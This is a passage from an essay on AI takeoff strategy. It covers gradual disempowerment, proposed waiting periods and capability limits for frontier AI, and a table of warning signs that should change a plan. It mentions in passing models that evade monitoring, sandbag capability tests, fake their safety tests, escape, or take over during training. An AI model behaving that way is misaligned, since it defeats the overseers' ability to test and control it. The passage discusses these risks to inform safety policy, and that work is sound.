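*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a very different danger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the people who run institutions have less reason to consider everyone else's interests. This could happen even if each replacement is sensible for whoever makes it and no AI plans a coup.

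The losses can also reinforce each other. If most wealth comes from automated firms, their owners can spend more on influencing governments, and governments funded mainly by taxes on those firms have less need to listen to voters. Similarly, states funded mainly by oil revenue often depend less on their citizens' consent. People could eventually lose all influence over their future, even if every AI had done what its owner wanted.

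If ordinary people lose 5% of their remaining influence every year, they have 36% left after twenty years and 13% after forty, although no single year looks like a crisis. A decisive act against a rogue AI would be useless in this case because there is no rogue AI, and a developer who watches only for misbehaving models will see nothing wrong. Steering could work, but only if enough people start before they lose the power to change course.

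This possibility weakens the case for steering as well as the case for a decisive act. In the two-world choice, steering earns ten points in the smooth world only if the planner steers towards the right thing. A planner who spends the whole budget on tests for deception could fail completely in this version of the smooth world.

The economist and blogger Noah Smith objects that the intelligence explosion is the wrong frame. If planners dropped that frame, they would worry less about whether AI research is speeding itself up and more about what existing systems can do and who has access to them. Astra's hacking ability, for example, would be just as dangerous if the feedback loop in AI research stopped tomorrow. But planners would still need to watch the loop, because Christiano's fear of losing control depends on how fast it runs.

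### Making progress smoother by rule

In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies proposed ways to slow AI down without stopping it. If AI might progress too fast for anyone to respond, a rule could slow it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes such restraint from safety progress and from risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step is. A speed limit gives safety researchers more time, but someone has to evaluate the risk well enough to know when the limit should apply.

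On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In effect, they wanted governments to have the means to slow development before anyone agreed on when to use them, which people with very different values of q can support.

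The plan needs AI to improve slowly and visibly enough for governments to build tools to slow or stop it and agree to use them. If one company finds an algorithm that takes an AI from harmless to overwhelming in a day, the tools will be no use unless they are already in place. They could also target the wrong quantity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss that part.

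Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he expected progress to seem fast even at that slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

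He proposed a speed limit instead. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

The growth equation shows why this might help. On the r = 1.5 path, doublings eight to twenty of software efficiency together take only 11 months. If each doubling requires a new model, and each new model has to wait 75 days, they take about 43 months. Under this rule, efficiency could never double in less than 75 days, however good the models became, which is the kind of speed limit that the strict definition of continuity requires.

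But the rule limits how often a company can start using a better model, not the size of each improvement. If every new model brings four doublings, the same stretch includes only about three waits, which add seven or eight months. A company that can use a new model for research only a few times a year also has a reason to make each one a bigger improvement. The rule could then slow average progress while making it less continuous.

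The waiting period therefore works only if each model is just a little more dangerous than the last and 60 to 90 days is long enough to find out how dangerous it is. If a model becomes able to take over during its own training, it is already that dangerous when the wait begins. The rule would keep it from officially designing its successor, but would not by itself prevent it from escaping or being stolen.

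The AI Futures Project calculated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
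| Wait of 14 days throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this almost too inadequate for words, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He imagines a takeoff that lasts six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would delay it by twelve weeks, even if the company could do nothing useful while waiting.

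Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the main reasons were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But the postponement may be worth more than those few days if Anthropic uses it to fix the weak security that worries Christiano.

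Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. This plan also allows for uncertainty, since it starts with the cautious option and specifies what discovery would end the pause.

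On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable.

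This plan uses rules to make progress happen in steps. It works only if danger rises steadily with whatever the companies measure, so that a model just below a limit is only slightly less dangerous than one just above it. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, or pretraining loss, as one of the measures. If a dangerous ability appears abruptly at a loss the rules still allow, a company can build the dangerous model while obeying every limit.

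Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply. His first objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 is the weaker model, scoring 137 on Anthropic's capability index to o3's 149.

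Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with almost no downside by changing the training so that loss gets worse but the model does not. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce AI that behaves in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

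Ivanov concludes that capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if his finding about open models also holds for the leading companies' models, which he thinks is far from certain. That delay would be useful, but if Kaplan's third objection is right, the remaining progress would come from the kind of training more likely to go wrong.

Kaplan also wants companies to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is. A jump in the ability to evade monitoring would still be hard to catch, since a model that evades monitoring well might also do badly on purpose when its developers test for that ability.

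### When to switch

A planner can work out in advance how strong the evidence has to be. If q starts at 50%, it passes 68% after an observation that is a little over twice as likely before a sharp turn as otherwise. The observation has to be almost nine times as likely if q starts at 20%. Writing down beforehand which observation would count makes it harder to explain away later.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, did something like this in November. He took METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. He concluded that if companies fail to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months. He thought most non-technical people in AI safety were working on plans that could not produce results that soon. He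 recommended persuading the companies directly or lobbying California's government. He would turn to lobbying Congress or the president if an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face happened within six months.

The best place to look for early signs is inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three public measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first is most useful alongside a measure of overall progress, because only progress that keeps accelerating after the one-off gain from automation suggests an r above 1.

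The table lists some observations that should change a plan. The lead times are rough, and several depend on rules that companies have only proposed.

| Observation | What to switch to | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all of a company's research, and progress speeds up with every new model | A pause, agreed while people can still respond | About a year |
| One model is years ahead on many unrelated tests | Emergency measures that people have already prepared | 14 days before Anthropic uses it for research, or 60–90 under Amodei's rule; none if the model itself is the danger |
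| Developers discover that several generations of models faked their safety tests | Strict containment, with no reliance on earlier results | Unknown, perhaps none |
| A rival steals a leading model or the recipe for it | International agreement, because one company's pause no longer holds the danger back | As long as the thief needs to build on it, probably months |
| AI does nearly all the research for several generations, and progress does not speed up | Steering | Probably years |
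| Wages and taxes on work shrink steadily as a share of the economy, while AI does what its owners want | Protecting people's economic and political power | Years, with no date that forces anyone to act |

The year in the first row comes from the r = 1.5 path. On that path, a planner who acts as soon as a doubling has taken only six months has eleven and a half months before doublings take less than three months. This assumes the planner notices the six-month doubling immediately. A delay of almost four months, like the one over Anthropic's early-warning threshold, would leave less than eight months.

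Any measure that takes longer to prepare than the time given in its row has to begin before the observation. A law that takes two years to pass would come too late in the first four rows but could still help in the last two. A company that suddenly learns its new model is years ahead of all others has no time to start building defences against theft.
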